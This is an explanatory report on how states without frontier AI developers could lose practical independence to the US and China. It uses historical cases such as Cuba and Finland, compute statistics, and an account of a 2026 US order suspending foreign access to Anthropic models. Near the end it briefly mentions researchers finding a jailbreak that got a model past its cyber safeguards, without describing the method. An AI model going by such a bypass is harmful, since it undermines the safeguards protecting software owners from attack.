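# How middle powers could lose real independence to the states that lead in AI

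## The argument and the words it uses

In June 2026 the United States government told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and customers abroad did not get Fable back until 1 July.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity* that access to the best AI models is now a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, from allies as well as rivals. If they are right, could a country that builds no such models keep its flag, its laws and its seat at the United Nations while the United States or China decides much of what it can do?

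A state has formal sovereignty, the legal side of independence, when it makes its own laws, signs its own treaties and answers to no foreign government. A vassal was a ruler who kept his land and title but owed an overlord tribute, soldiers or a compliant foreign policy. The princes of Wallachia and Moldavia governed on roughly those terms for centuries while they paid the Ottoman sultan. Quasi-vassalage is a name for the modern version, in which a state stays independent in law but in practice must shape important policies to suit a stronger state that it depends on. No treaty records the submission. The definition is limited to important policies because nearly every country depends on another for something, and separate tests are needed to tell lost independence from ordinary dependence.

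Scholars disagree about which countries are "middle powers". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that writers on international relations classify states by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or what the states call themselves. Anton Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, uses the term for advanced economies other than the two AI leaders, such as much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada. Schwab and colleagues think this definition is too narrow, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They count a jurisdiction as a middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, influence or regulatory activity to affect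 how companies deploy AI.

In this report, a middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no developer of frontier models. This definition leaves some awkward cases. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and both firms train general-purpose models. But Schwab and colleagues, using outside estimates as of July 2026, place both below the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which they take from Californian law. Britain has Google DeepMind in London, but DeepMind's owner is American.

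A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI state is one whose firms build such models and whose government can control who gets them, which at present means the United States and China. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed cloud, and they never hold its weights, which are its trained parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The developer may stop publishing new versions but cannot recall the copies already out.

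Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training a model uses a great deal of compute up front, while inference, which is running the trained model, uses some for each request. A country that could never afford to train a frontier model may still be able to run one. Chips and data centres are the bottom layers of the AI stack, below cloud services, models and applications. Governments use the phrase "sovereign AI" loosely for policies meant to give them control over some or all of these layers. For that reason, Woodward and Rogoyski ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition.

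### The five steps

Different writers make different parts of the case for expecting quasi-vassalage. The combined argument has five steps, each raising a question that needs its own investigation.

1. Frontier AI becomes a core economic and military input. (How much does a country need the best models, as opposed to good ones?)
2. Few states can make it. (Could a middle power build its own, alone or with allies?)
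3. Those states can withhold it. (Can a government really cut off access to a foreign model, and does it help to have the data centre on home soil?)
4. Dependent states lack substitutes, and they lack leverage, meaning anything they could credibly offer or hold back to make the other side keep a bargain. (Can open-weight models replace the foreign service? What does the country have that Washington or Beijing would miss?)
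5. So dependent states will trade policy for access. (How would an observer tell that from the normal give and take between allies?)

All five steps have to hold for the conclusion to follow. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). Each step can also be more true of some countries than others. For example, the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers cannot do without, so the claim that middle powers lack leverage is much weaker there than in most places.

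In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Tom Reed asked Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, why an AI lead of a few months should matter so much. Reed pointed out that the United States already outmatches most countries in most domains, and that those countries are doing "kind of fine". Leicht agreed that the delay hardly matters if a European firm learns of a new material a few months after an American one and a factory needs 24 months to ship anything anyway. But he worries that the delay will matter more as factories automate and product cycles shorten. The leader would build and test first, feed the results back into its models, and start every following round ahead. It might also patent the results before anyone else gets to them. American labs would meanwhile use their own best models to improve the next ones, and could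 refuse to let competitors use them this way.

This argument is conditional, and its condition may not hold. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil argue that the outcome depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. These two variables give four possible worlds, and the case for quasi-vassalage is strongest in only one, which they call Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large. A chokepoint is a supplier or hub that others cannot quickly replace, so whoever controls it can cut them off. They add that the two variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute may produce both the speed and the gap.

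Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted withholding in May 2026, a month before the order to Anthropic. It gave three reasons why access to frontier AI would become scarce and selective. First, developers and security agencies fear misuse and copying. Second, governments that start restricting access for safety's sake will find other uses for that power. The third and least obvious reason is that AI is sold under different conditions from ordinary software. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, so a large foreign market is worth having and hard to refuse, but each extra user of a frontier model consumes scarce compute, so foreign customers compete with domestic ones. Being a big, willing buyer therefore protects a country less than it did with software such as Microsoft Office.

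The last step, from dependence to obedience, has the least evidence. Leicht's support for it is that the Trump administration links separate issues when it bargains, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. This does not show that a dependent government gives way, or on how much. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the opposite tendency, familiar from research on economic coercion, in which states that are cut off start looking for ways to end their dependence, and look faster after repeated cut-offs.

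### How concentrated frontier AI is

The claim that few states can make frontier AI is the easiest to check against numbers, though the numbers measure different things.

The newest figures for compute come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a page on which the research group Epoch AI tracks the balance between countries. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves around 18% for everyone else. China's share is probably the least certain of the three, because customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips. Epoch AI has separately estimated that chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, reached China illegally through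 2025.

A chip's location does not determine who owns it. By Epoch AI's count of purchases, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These firms run data centres on several continents, so some of the 18% of compute outside the two leading states belongs to American companies. That may be why Woodward and Rogoyski, citing an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, say the two states control about 90% of compute, while the customs method gives them 82%.

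Many articles, including Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations, still use older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These come from a May 2025 survey of known chip clusters. The change from 15% to 10% is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the two methods count different things.

The usual source for counts of models is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list that Epoch AI curates by hand. As of 12 February 2026, the list showed that American institutions had released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being heavily cited, so "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Each model is credited to every country where at least one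 author works at an institution, so some models are counted more than once. Countries other than the United States and China have an even smaller share of training compute. Dror Poleg adds up the estimated compute used to train the models on Epoch AI's list, splitting multinational projects equally between countries, and in data to August 2026 the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

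Investment is the most lopsided of the three. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, a Stanford figure that Woodward and Rogoyski also use. Segal's figure for 2024 was a little over $109 billion. Shimabukuro (2026), also drawing on Stanford's index, says the American total was about 23 times China's, which would put China near $12 billion. The comparison leaves out state spending, which is a serious omission for China in particular.

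A middle power looking for a second supplier would find the two leaders very unequal. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese firms can give away model weights at little cost, but running models for dozens of foreign governments and their economies would take far more compute.

### Who believes it

Leicht comes closest to accepting the whole argument. In an interview Tom Reed recorded on 19 June 2026, a week after the Anthropic shutdown began, Leicht said that once the gap in leverage is wide enough, it becomes hard to see European countries as "sovereign nations in a relevant sense". Losing access to American AI would hurt them far more than anything they could threaten would hurt the United States. He thinks Europeans might well grow richer from cheaper and better American products but would lose relative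 power. He does not treat this outcome as settled, and still hopes for an arrangement in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply the factories, machinery and testing that turn AI's ideas into goods.

Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he tentatively concluded that the leader in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He was unsure the leader would do this, because American firms would compete to sell abroad and most of the factories and workers that AI could direct are outside the United States. A spring 2026 post in the Forethought newsletter was more pessimistic about what happens if middle powers do nothing. It says they could become "supplicants"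 of the United States and urges them to bargain for access while they still have something to bargain with.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the argument in its starkest form. It considers a world with no international agreement to hold back dangerous AI, in which AI comes to automate AI research and the leader's advantage then only grows. A middle power that backs one superpower and hopes it wins is making what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the ally has no recourse against anything the patron later does, including breaches of its sovereignty. The paper's forecast is much less definite if progress stalls before AI can automate research, although it still predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if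 foreign companies automate large parts of their economies. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes a milder argument that does not rely on superintelligence. As AI becomes an instrument of national power, it argues, states may manage access to it by alliance and sphere of influence, to the disadvantage of countries that control little AI of their own.

### Who doubts it

The doubters mostly accept that AI is concentrated in a few states but dispute what follows from it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats alignment with a superpower as one of several strategies, and one that a country can pursue from a position of strength. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up on full technological independence in exchange for American models and a large data-centre project. Chatham House calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal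 state". Leicht disagrees. He told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates were in no position to ask for much, and that persuading Washington to allow any chip exports was already difficult. Either way, few middle powers have as much capital and energy to bargain with as the Emirates.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (January 2026) uses South Korea, Singapore and India to show another way for middle powers to keep their independence: they can delay, hedge, align on some issues but not others, and act as go-betweens for rival regimes. These countries do have room for manoeuvre, but their positions are unusually strong, and the study came out five months before Washington showed that it would cut off its allies' access to a model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) argues that no middle power can match the leaders alone, but that together they can keep some meaningful choice. Stanford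 FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly treats "AI agency", the ability to carry out choices that serve the national interest, as the realistic goal, and argues that some domestic capacity is useful partly because it may deter others from cutting a country off.

Segal's doubt is about the technology. He says superintelligence is "not a given" and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. But he thinks middle powers will never catch up if models keep needing huge amounts of power, chips and capital, and if AI starts to improve itself.

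### An invented country

Claims about "middle powers" in general are hard to test because the term covers countries as different as Japan and Chile. This report therefore uses one example country with fixed numbers, Ruritania, a name economists and lawyers have long used for imaginary countries.

Ruritania has 50 million people and a GDP of $1.5 trillion, or $30,000 a head. Its government employs 400,000 civil servants, a number that can be used to estimate how much inference the state would need if all of them used AI at work. The country has no frontier AI developer. One Ruritanian firm sells foreign chipmakers a part used in chipmaking. Whether that gives Ruritania leverage depends on how long the chipmakers would take to find another supplier.

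American private investment in AI in 2025 equalled about 19% of Ruritania's annual GDP. The countries outside the United States and China have 18% of the world's AI compute and a combined GDP of roughly $67 trillion. If they divided that compute in proportion to GDP, Ruritania would have about 2.2% of it, or 0.4% of the world total. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so Ruritania would have a little under 70,000. The real figure for an ordinary economy is probably lower, since the Gulf states and a few data-centre hubs have more than their share, and American companies would own some of the chips in Ruritania.

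## How to tell lost independence from ordinary dependence

A country like Ruritania would depend on foreigners even without AI. It would import fuel and medicines, fly fighter jets that need foreign spare parts, and settle much of its trade in another country's currency. What its suppliers can do with that dependence, and what they have done with it, determines whether it is still independent. Historians and political scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly in cases involving sugar, railways and armies.

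### What a state can lose and still be a state

In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) pointed out that people use "sovereignty" to mean four different things, and that a state can have some of them without the others.

| Kind of sovereignty | What it consists of | A state that lacked it, in Krasner's examples |
|---|---|---|
| International legal | Other states recognise the country and sign treaties with it | None needed here: this is the part that survives |
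| Vattelian (after the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel) | No outsider holds authority over the country's internal affairs | Eastern European states under Soviet domination |
| Domestic | Its authorities can run the country, and people accept them | Zaire/Congo in the 1990s |
| Interdependence | It controls what crosses its borders | Somalia in the late 1990s |

A state in quasi-vassalage loses its Vattelian sovereignty but keeps its legal sovereignty. This combination is common. Krasner denies that there was ever a time when states left each other's internal affairs alone, and his earlier book *Sovereignty* found that rulers have usually followed the rules about recognition but have broken the rule against interference much more freely.

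These distinctions help in judging products marketed as "sovereign AI". In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) sort AI policies by Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty and warn that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models using their own definition of the word. Storing data at home, for example, gives a government more control over what crosses its border, which Krasner calls interdependence sovereignty. But it does not by itself stop a foreign government from ordering the supplier to end the service.

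Krasner also separated four ways in which rulers lose autonomy. They may sign a convention, such as a human rights accord, that they would keep whatever others did. They may make a contract, giving up some freedom on condition that the other side delivers. A stronger state may use coercion, a credible threat that the weaker state can still defy if it accepts the consequences. Or it may use imposition, when the target is too weak to refuse. One relationship can pass through several of these. Ruritania might sign a contract for a foreign model because the price is good, and face coercion five years later when its tax office can no longer work without the model.

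### Control without annexation

*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), by the British historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, is the standard account of how a powerful state can steer a country it doesn't own. It argues that studying only the formal colonies misses much of the British Empire. Less than half of Britain's foreign investment in 1913 was inside the formal empire, and Latin America alone held £999 million, over a quarter of the total. Britain preferred "trade with informal control if possible" and annexed territory when that failed. Historians call this kind of control without annexation informal empire.

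Two of Britain's techniques matter for AI. The first was to close off alternatives. Britain did not formally rule the Boer republics of southern Africa between 1852 and 1877, but they depended on British ports, and Britain kept them dependent by annexing Natal and keeping the Boers out of Delagoa Bay and St Lucia Bay. The second was to rely on local interests. Once Argentina and Brazil depended on foreign trade, the classes that lived off that trade worked in local politics to preserve the conditions it needed, so Britain seldom had to intervene or threaten anyone.

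That second mechanism makes the theory hard to test. If British threats are evidence of control and the absence of threats is evidence of deeper control, nothing could count against the theory. Argentine landowners may simply have wanted what London wanted. Historians have never agreed on how broadly to apply the term "informal empire", and Bernard Attard notes in *Informal Empire* that it has been contentious since 1953. Gallagher and Robinson do describe cases where British control failed, which make the theory easier to test. British business turned the American cotton South into something like a colonial economy and hoped to do the same with the Midwest, but the industrial regions of the United States were politically strong enough to win tariffs and develop independently.

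A sphere of influence is narrower. David Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, uses the term for an arrangement in which a dominant state forbids weaker ones to ally with other potential great powers. He calls the economic counterpart, a ban on dealing with rival powers, an economic zone. A state inside a sphere may still run its own schools and budget. American and Chinese AI blocs that each barred the other's equipment would be closest to Lake's economic zones.

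Lake, an American political scientist, gives the most favourable account of subordination. He treats it as a bargain in which the dominant state supplies order (protection from attack, secure property, agreements that hold) and the weaker one complies with its commands and regards them as legitimate. In his account, hierarchy is a matter of degree and grows with the number of things the dominant state can rightfully command, from a ban on hostile alliances to the running of the whole country. He finds that subordinate states trade more, get more help in a crisis and tend to follow the dominant state into wars where they have no direct interest. An earlier statistical study by Lake found that they also spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence, from which he concluded that "subordination pays".

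Lake's definition of authority requires consent, so it excludes obedience out of fear alone. In his bargain, weaker states withdraw their consent if the patron stops delivering. A state that has no way to withdraw its consent is no longer in a bargain, which is a useful warning sign of lost independence.

### Four tests

None of these writers proposed a checklist. The four tests below are a synthesis of their accounts.

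**Exit.** Can the country afford to end the dependence, and can it do so in time? The Boer republics could not reach the sea without passing through a British port. Time matters as much as money, because a substitute that takes three years to arrive does not help against a threat that takes effect within days.

One sign of lost independence is that a supplier demands changes to unrelated policies as a condition of supply. A developer that asks to vet users of a dangerous model is protecting its product, whereas a government that threatens to withhold the model unless Ruritania repeals a tax on digital companies is using supply to change an unrelated policy. A demand to keep a rival's chips out of the data centre falls in between, because it protects the supplier's technology but also makes it harder for Ruritania to switch suppliers.

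**Anticipation.** Does the government drop policies it prefers because it fears the supplier's reaction, before anyone has asked it to? This is how informal empire works, but a claim that it has happened needs independent evidence, or it becomes as unfalsifiable as the theory of informal empire. The evidence should include a draft bill, manifesto promise or cabinet minute showing that the government wanted the policy, and some sign that it gave the policy up out of fear of the supplier.

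One test of whether a country has lost its independence is whether it can retaliate. This is roughly where Krasner draws the line between coercion and imposition. The retaliation has to hurt the people who make the decision, and soon enough to influence it.

Exit and retaliation both limit what a supplier can extract, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a cut-off costs Ruritania *c* dollars a year, a replacement takes *t* years, and the government puts the chance that the supplier carries out its threat at *p*. A government that thinks only about money will give up any policy worth less to it than *p × c × t*. If losing the model costs 0.5% of GDP a year ($7.5 billion), replacement takes six months and *p* is 20%, the supplier can extract a policy worth up to $750 million. A standby contract that shortened the gap to one month would reduce that to $125 million. The ability to retaliate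 lowers *p*, because a supplier that expects to be hurt is less likely to act. The inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the important risk that a government that gives way may face another demand the next month.

A country that can neither exit nor retaliate is exposed, but it may go decades without facing an unrelated demand. It becomes a quasi-vassal when linkage or anticipation also occurs repeatedly on important policies. A single defeat is not enough to make a country a quasi-vassal, as Britain's experience shows. In 1956, the United States helped force Britain out of the Suez Canal zone within weeks by refusing to support the pound. In the following decade, Britain still relied on Washington to defend the pound, but Harold Wilson's government refused to send troops to Vietnam.

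### Cuba, 1901 to 1934

Cuba is the clearest case, though strictly speaking it goes beyond quasi-vassalage, because its own constitution recorded the submission. American troops occupied the island after the war of 1898, and the United States Congress would let them leave only once Cuba had accepted terms named after Senator Orville Platt. The *Platt Amendment* (1903, National Archives) barred Cuba from making treaties that impaired its independence and from taking on debt that its ordinary revenues couldn't service. It also required Cuba to provide land for American naval stations and to consent to American intervention to preserve its independence and maintain adequate government. Elihu Root, the secretary of war who drafted much of it, partly modelled it on Britain's hold over Egypt.

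Louis Pérez's *Cuba Under the Platt Amendment* (1986) describes how Root assured the Cuban delegates that intervention did not mean meddling in their government. They accepted the amendment in June 1901, when their choice had become, in Pérez's words, "limited sovereignty or no sovereignty". The United States intervened in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920.

Some of the demands had nothing to do with order or defence. In December 1911 the Cuban congress voted to suspend parts of the civil service law so that the state could dismiss employees who had sided with Spain. The State Department published a note threatening intervention, and President José Miguel Gómez withdrew his support for the measure.

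Ten years later, Washington used Cuba's need for loans to influence its government. Sugar prices had collapsed, and the government had spent $182 million in a year against revenues of $108 million. General Enoch Crowder arrived in January 1921 as the American president's special representative, aboard a battleship that he used as his office for most of the year. New York banks would not lend to Cuba without the State Department's approval. Washington required new taxes and a budget of $59 million, plus at most $6 million for unforeseen spending, before Cuba could borrow just $5 million from J. P. Morgan. President Alfredo Zayas agreed on 16 October 1921. Within a month the State Department wanted deeper cuts, and he gave way again. From March 1922 Crowder sent him fifteen memoranda on matters that included the lottery, municipal government and the electoral board. That June The Spectator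 (1922) noted that Cuba was an independent state with ministers in foreign capitals and a seat in the League of Nations, and that its cabinet had reportedly resigned after ten American notes in three months.

Cuba fails on linkage, and also on exit, since it could neither borrow nor find allies elsewhere. Anticipation is harder to establish. Pérez thinks that by 1920 it was increasingly impossible to tell where Cuban initiative ended and American influence began, and both sides in that year's disputed election had appealed to Washington for help. In December 1931, President Gerardo Machado paid Chase Bank $2.2 million two weeks early, although by 1932 the government owed most civil servants six months' pay. Fear of Washington could explain this, but so could Chase's loans to Machado personally and to his businesses.

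Cuba had almost no means of retaliation, but it could delay. In a 1922 telegram, Crowder complained that he had twice failed to get a reliable audit from the government and was having trouble with the lottery. Cuba's only real threat was collapse, which would have obliged the Americans to govern the island themselves. By the late 1920s Washington had stopped enforcing the debt article, and Machado borrowed freely. Though the treaty had not changed, its enforcement had, so a country's position has to be judged period by period. Franklin Roosevelt's government gave up the Platt Amendment in 1934 but kept the naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

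### Finland after 1948

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, lost territory both times and kept its own government. The treaty of friendship it signed with Moscow in April 1948 was narrow by the standards of the time. Finland promised to resist an attack by Germany or its allies through Finnish territory, with Soviet help if both sides agreed it was needed, and to consult with Moscow if such an attack threatened. The treaty recognised Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts. It did not cover debts or who could sit in the cabinet.

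In August 1958 the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a Finnish coalition government that included conservatives and left out the communists, whose electoral alliance had just become the largest group in parliament. The Soviet Union responded by leaving its ambassador's post in Helsinki empty and holding up trade talks. The Agrarian ministers resigned in December and the government fell. This is a clear case of linkage, because the Soviet Union made trade depend on who governed Finland.

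In October 1961 Moscow sent Finland a note proposing military consultations under the treaty. President Urho Kekkonen flew to Novosibirsk and persuaded Nikita Khrushchev to postpone them, arguing that they would alarm the rest of Scandinavia. Olavi Honka, the candidate of a broad coalition against Kekkonen, dropped out of the presidential race at the news of the trip. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was aiming at the Finnish election or at West Germany, then at the centre of the Berlin crisis.

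Finland does worst on anticipation. In 1947, before the treaty existed, its government turned down an invitation to join the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme, because it feared the Soviet reaction. In 1974 Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Finnish publisher declined to publish *The Gulag Archipelago*, so readers got a translation printed in Sweden. West German politicians coined the word "Finlandisation" for this self-restraint, as a warning to their own public.

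But Finland could also say no. It kept most of its trade with the West, joined the European Free Trade Association as an associate in 1961, signed a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973, and turned down a Soviet suggestion of joint military exercises in 1978. It also had some power to retaliate. The Red Army had learned in the winter of 1939 that an invasion would bring heavy losses, and heavy pressure on Finland might have pushed neutral Sweden towards NATO. On the four tests, Finland was a quasi-vassal in foreign policy and, at moments, in the choice of its leaders, but not in economic policy or in its courts and parliament. The contrast with Cuba suggests that an exit in one field, here trade, does a good deal to keep pressure in another from spreading.

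### Growing rich while dependent

Dependency theory, which took shape mainly in Latin America, implies that such countries would lose economic growth as well as choices. Andre Gunder Frank argued in 1966 that rich "metropolitan" economies drain the poorer "satellites" tied to them, and that satellites develop most when those ties are weakest. South Korea and Taiwan are the standard counterexamples. Both relied on the United States for defence, early aid and later export markets, and both grew very fast from the 1960s. Defenders reply that Washington had Cold War reasons to let them protect their industries. That is true, but it doesn't make Frank's prediction correct. Others in the same tradition, notably Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, had already argued that growth and dependence can go together. Argentina, Gallagher and Robinson's example, also grew fast, doubling its exports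 in the 1880s.

A middle power could grow richer while losing its independence to a state that leads in AI, so prosperity is the wrong thing to measure. In 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, after heavy pressure from Washington, and in 1988 American pressure ended Taiwan's nuclear weapons research. Many people would be glad of both outcomes, and a protector has an interest in whether its ally builds a bomb, so the linkage is weaker than in Cuba's case. Still, both countries were growing rich when their governments gave up something they thought important for their survival because they could not risk losing American protection.

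Ruritania might be right to accept subordination, since Lake finds that subordinate states are safer, trade more and save on defence. Chatham House recommends alignment for some countries, on the condition that they keep options for an exit and the technical staff to judge what they are buying. But saving on defence can make exit harder, because a country that has spent little on its army for thirty years cannot rebuild it in one year. Lake measures what subordinate states save, but his figures include little about the policies they gave up in return.

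A common objection is that countries already depend on foreign satellites, payment systems and weapons without becoming vassals. Often they have a second source. Europe has Galileo, its alternative to the American GPS. Russia moved domestic card payments onto its own system after a scare in 2014, so cards issued by Russian banks still worked inside the country when Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022. Where countries have no second source, the record is mixed. The US carried out its threat to expel Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, but Turkey kept the missiles.

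### What AI might change

How fast a foreign supplier can cut off service doesn't clearly separate lost independence from ordinary dependence. An AI developer can switch off a model in a day, and a card network can leave a country about as fast.

Breadth of use is a better test. A fighter jet matters to the air force, but a single AI model might serve Ruritania's tax office, hospitals, banks and army, so one decision abroad would affect all of them. That raises *c* in the sum above, by an amount that depends on how much those users need the best model rather than a good one.

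Using foreign AI may also lengthen *t*. Chatham House warns that lock-in can happen ["through stealth"](#), as proprietary interfaces, data formats and staff training accumulate. Pipelines also create some lock-in, but AI does the work of the people who would have to manage without it. If Ruritania's 400,000 civil servants hand their drafting and analysis to a foreign model for ten years, they may lose some of the skill needed to switch. Nobody has measured this loss of skill at the scale of a state.

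The comparison with oil is less reassuring. Oil-producing countries in the Middle East granted foreign companies sweeping concessions in the twentieth century, but were eventually able to take back the fields because the oil was on their own territory. Yew and colleagues concede that their analogy fails here, since AI companies present themselves as supplying the resource rather than extracting it. A government that buys access to a closed model has no comparable resource on its own territory to nationalise.

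Unlike earlier utilities, AI models also answer questions. GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. That contradicted Seoul's position and spurred Korean efforts to build their own models. Nobody in Washington had demanded anything, so this case meets none of the four tests. It is closer to the spread of a foreign newspaper than to Crowder's memoranda.

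Evidence for most of these differences does not exist yet, but a government can produce some of it cheaply. For example, Ruritania could move one ministry to a second supplier for a month and record what stopped working and how long it took to fix.

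## Can access to a foreign model be cut off?

Access can be cut off, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. It is harder to judge how long Washington could keep up a cut-off, and whether it could cut off a single country to get something from it.

### Control of the hub

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the usual explanation. Commercial networks tend to concentrate traffic in a few hubs, because newcomers join the systems that others already use, as banks do with payment systems. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every cell. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries most messages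 between banks, has been used both ways. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud platforms that serve them. In some ways this hub is easier to control than SWIFT. Washington needed European help to cut Iran off from SWIFT, but Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies. Developers also serve each customer through an account, so they can refuse one ministry and keep serving another.

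A foreign provider can also keep what customers send it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can study jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Later that month, Anthropic promised to tell the US government promptly about significant patterns of misuse. This is sensible security practice, but if Ruritania's trade ministry used Fable to prepare for talks with Washington, Anthropic, which has to obey American courts, would hold a month of the ministry's drafts.

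The theory explains less well why AI customers stay with a supplier. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks are on it, whereas Ruritania's tax office gains little from the French tax office using the same model. If it pays the cost of switching, it can move to any supplier that is good enough. Cutting off access to AI should therefore drive customers away faster than cutting off access to a financial network. After the June order, CEPA, a Washington think tank, thought that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers, and that cheap Chinese models would benefit.

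### From chips to models

American controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later extended the restrictions to countries through which chips might reach China. The rules cover many chips made abroad because their makers use American technology. These rules did not stop anyone from using American models over the internet.

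In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under an American arms embargo got almost none, and everyone else, including Poland, a NATO member, faced caps on the computing power they could import. The framework also placed the first export control on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This control would not have affected a foreign ministry that used such a model through its developer's service, because the weights stay with the developer. It would have mattered if an American company had wanted to install the model in a data centre in the ministry's country.

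Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the framework.

A developer imposed the next restriction on models. In April 2026, The Information reported, Anthropic shared its new model Mythos with selected partners instead of selling it to the public. Anthropic had found that a preview version could discover critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and it considered no safeguard good enough for a general release. The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to a copy of its home page in Robelk's post *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*. A private company in San Francisco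 was therefore deciding, before any government order, which organisations in which countries could use the best available tool to find flaws in their own systems.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged this kind of model too disruptive to release. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards.

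Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, passed the finding to the administration.

The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Its later tests supported this, though the company was defending its own product. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku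 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received an "is-informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Export controls normally work through published lists. With an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

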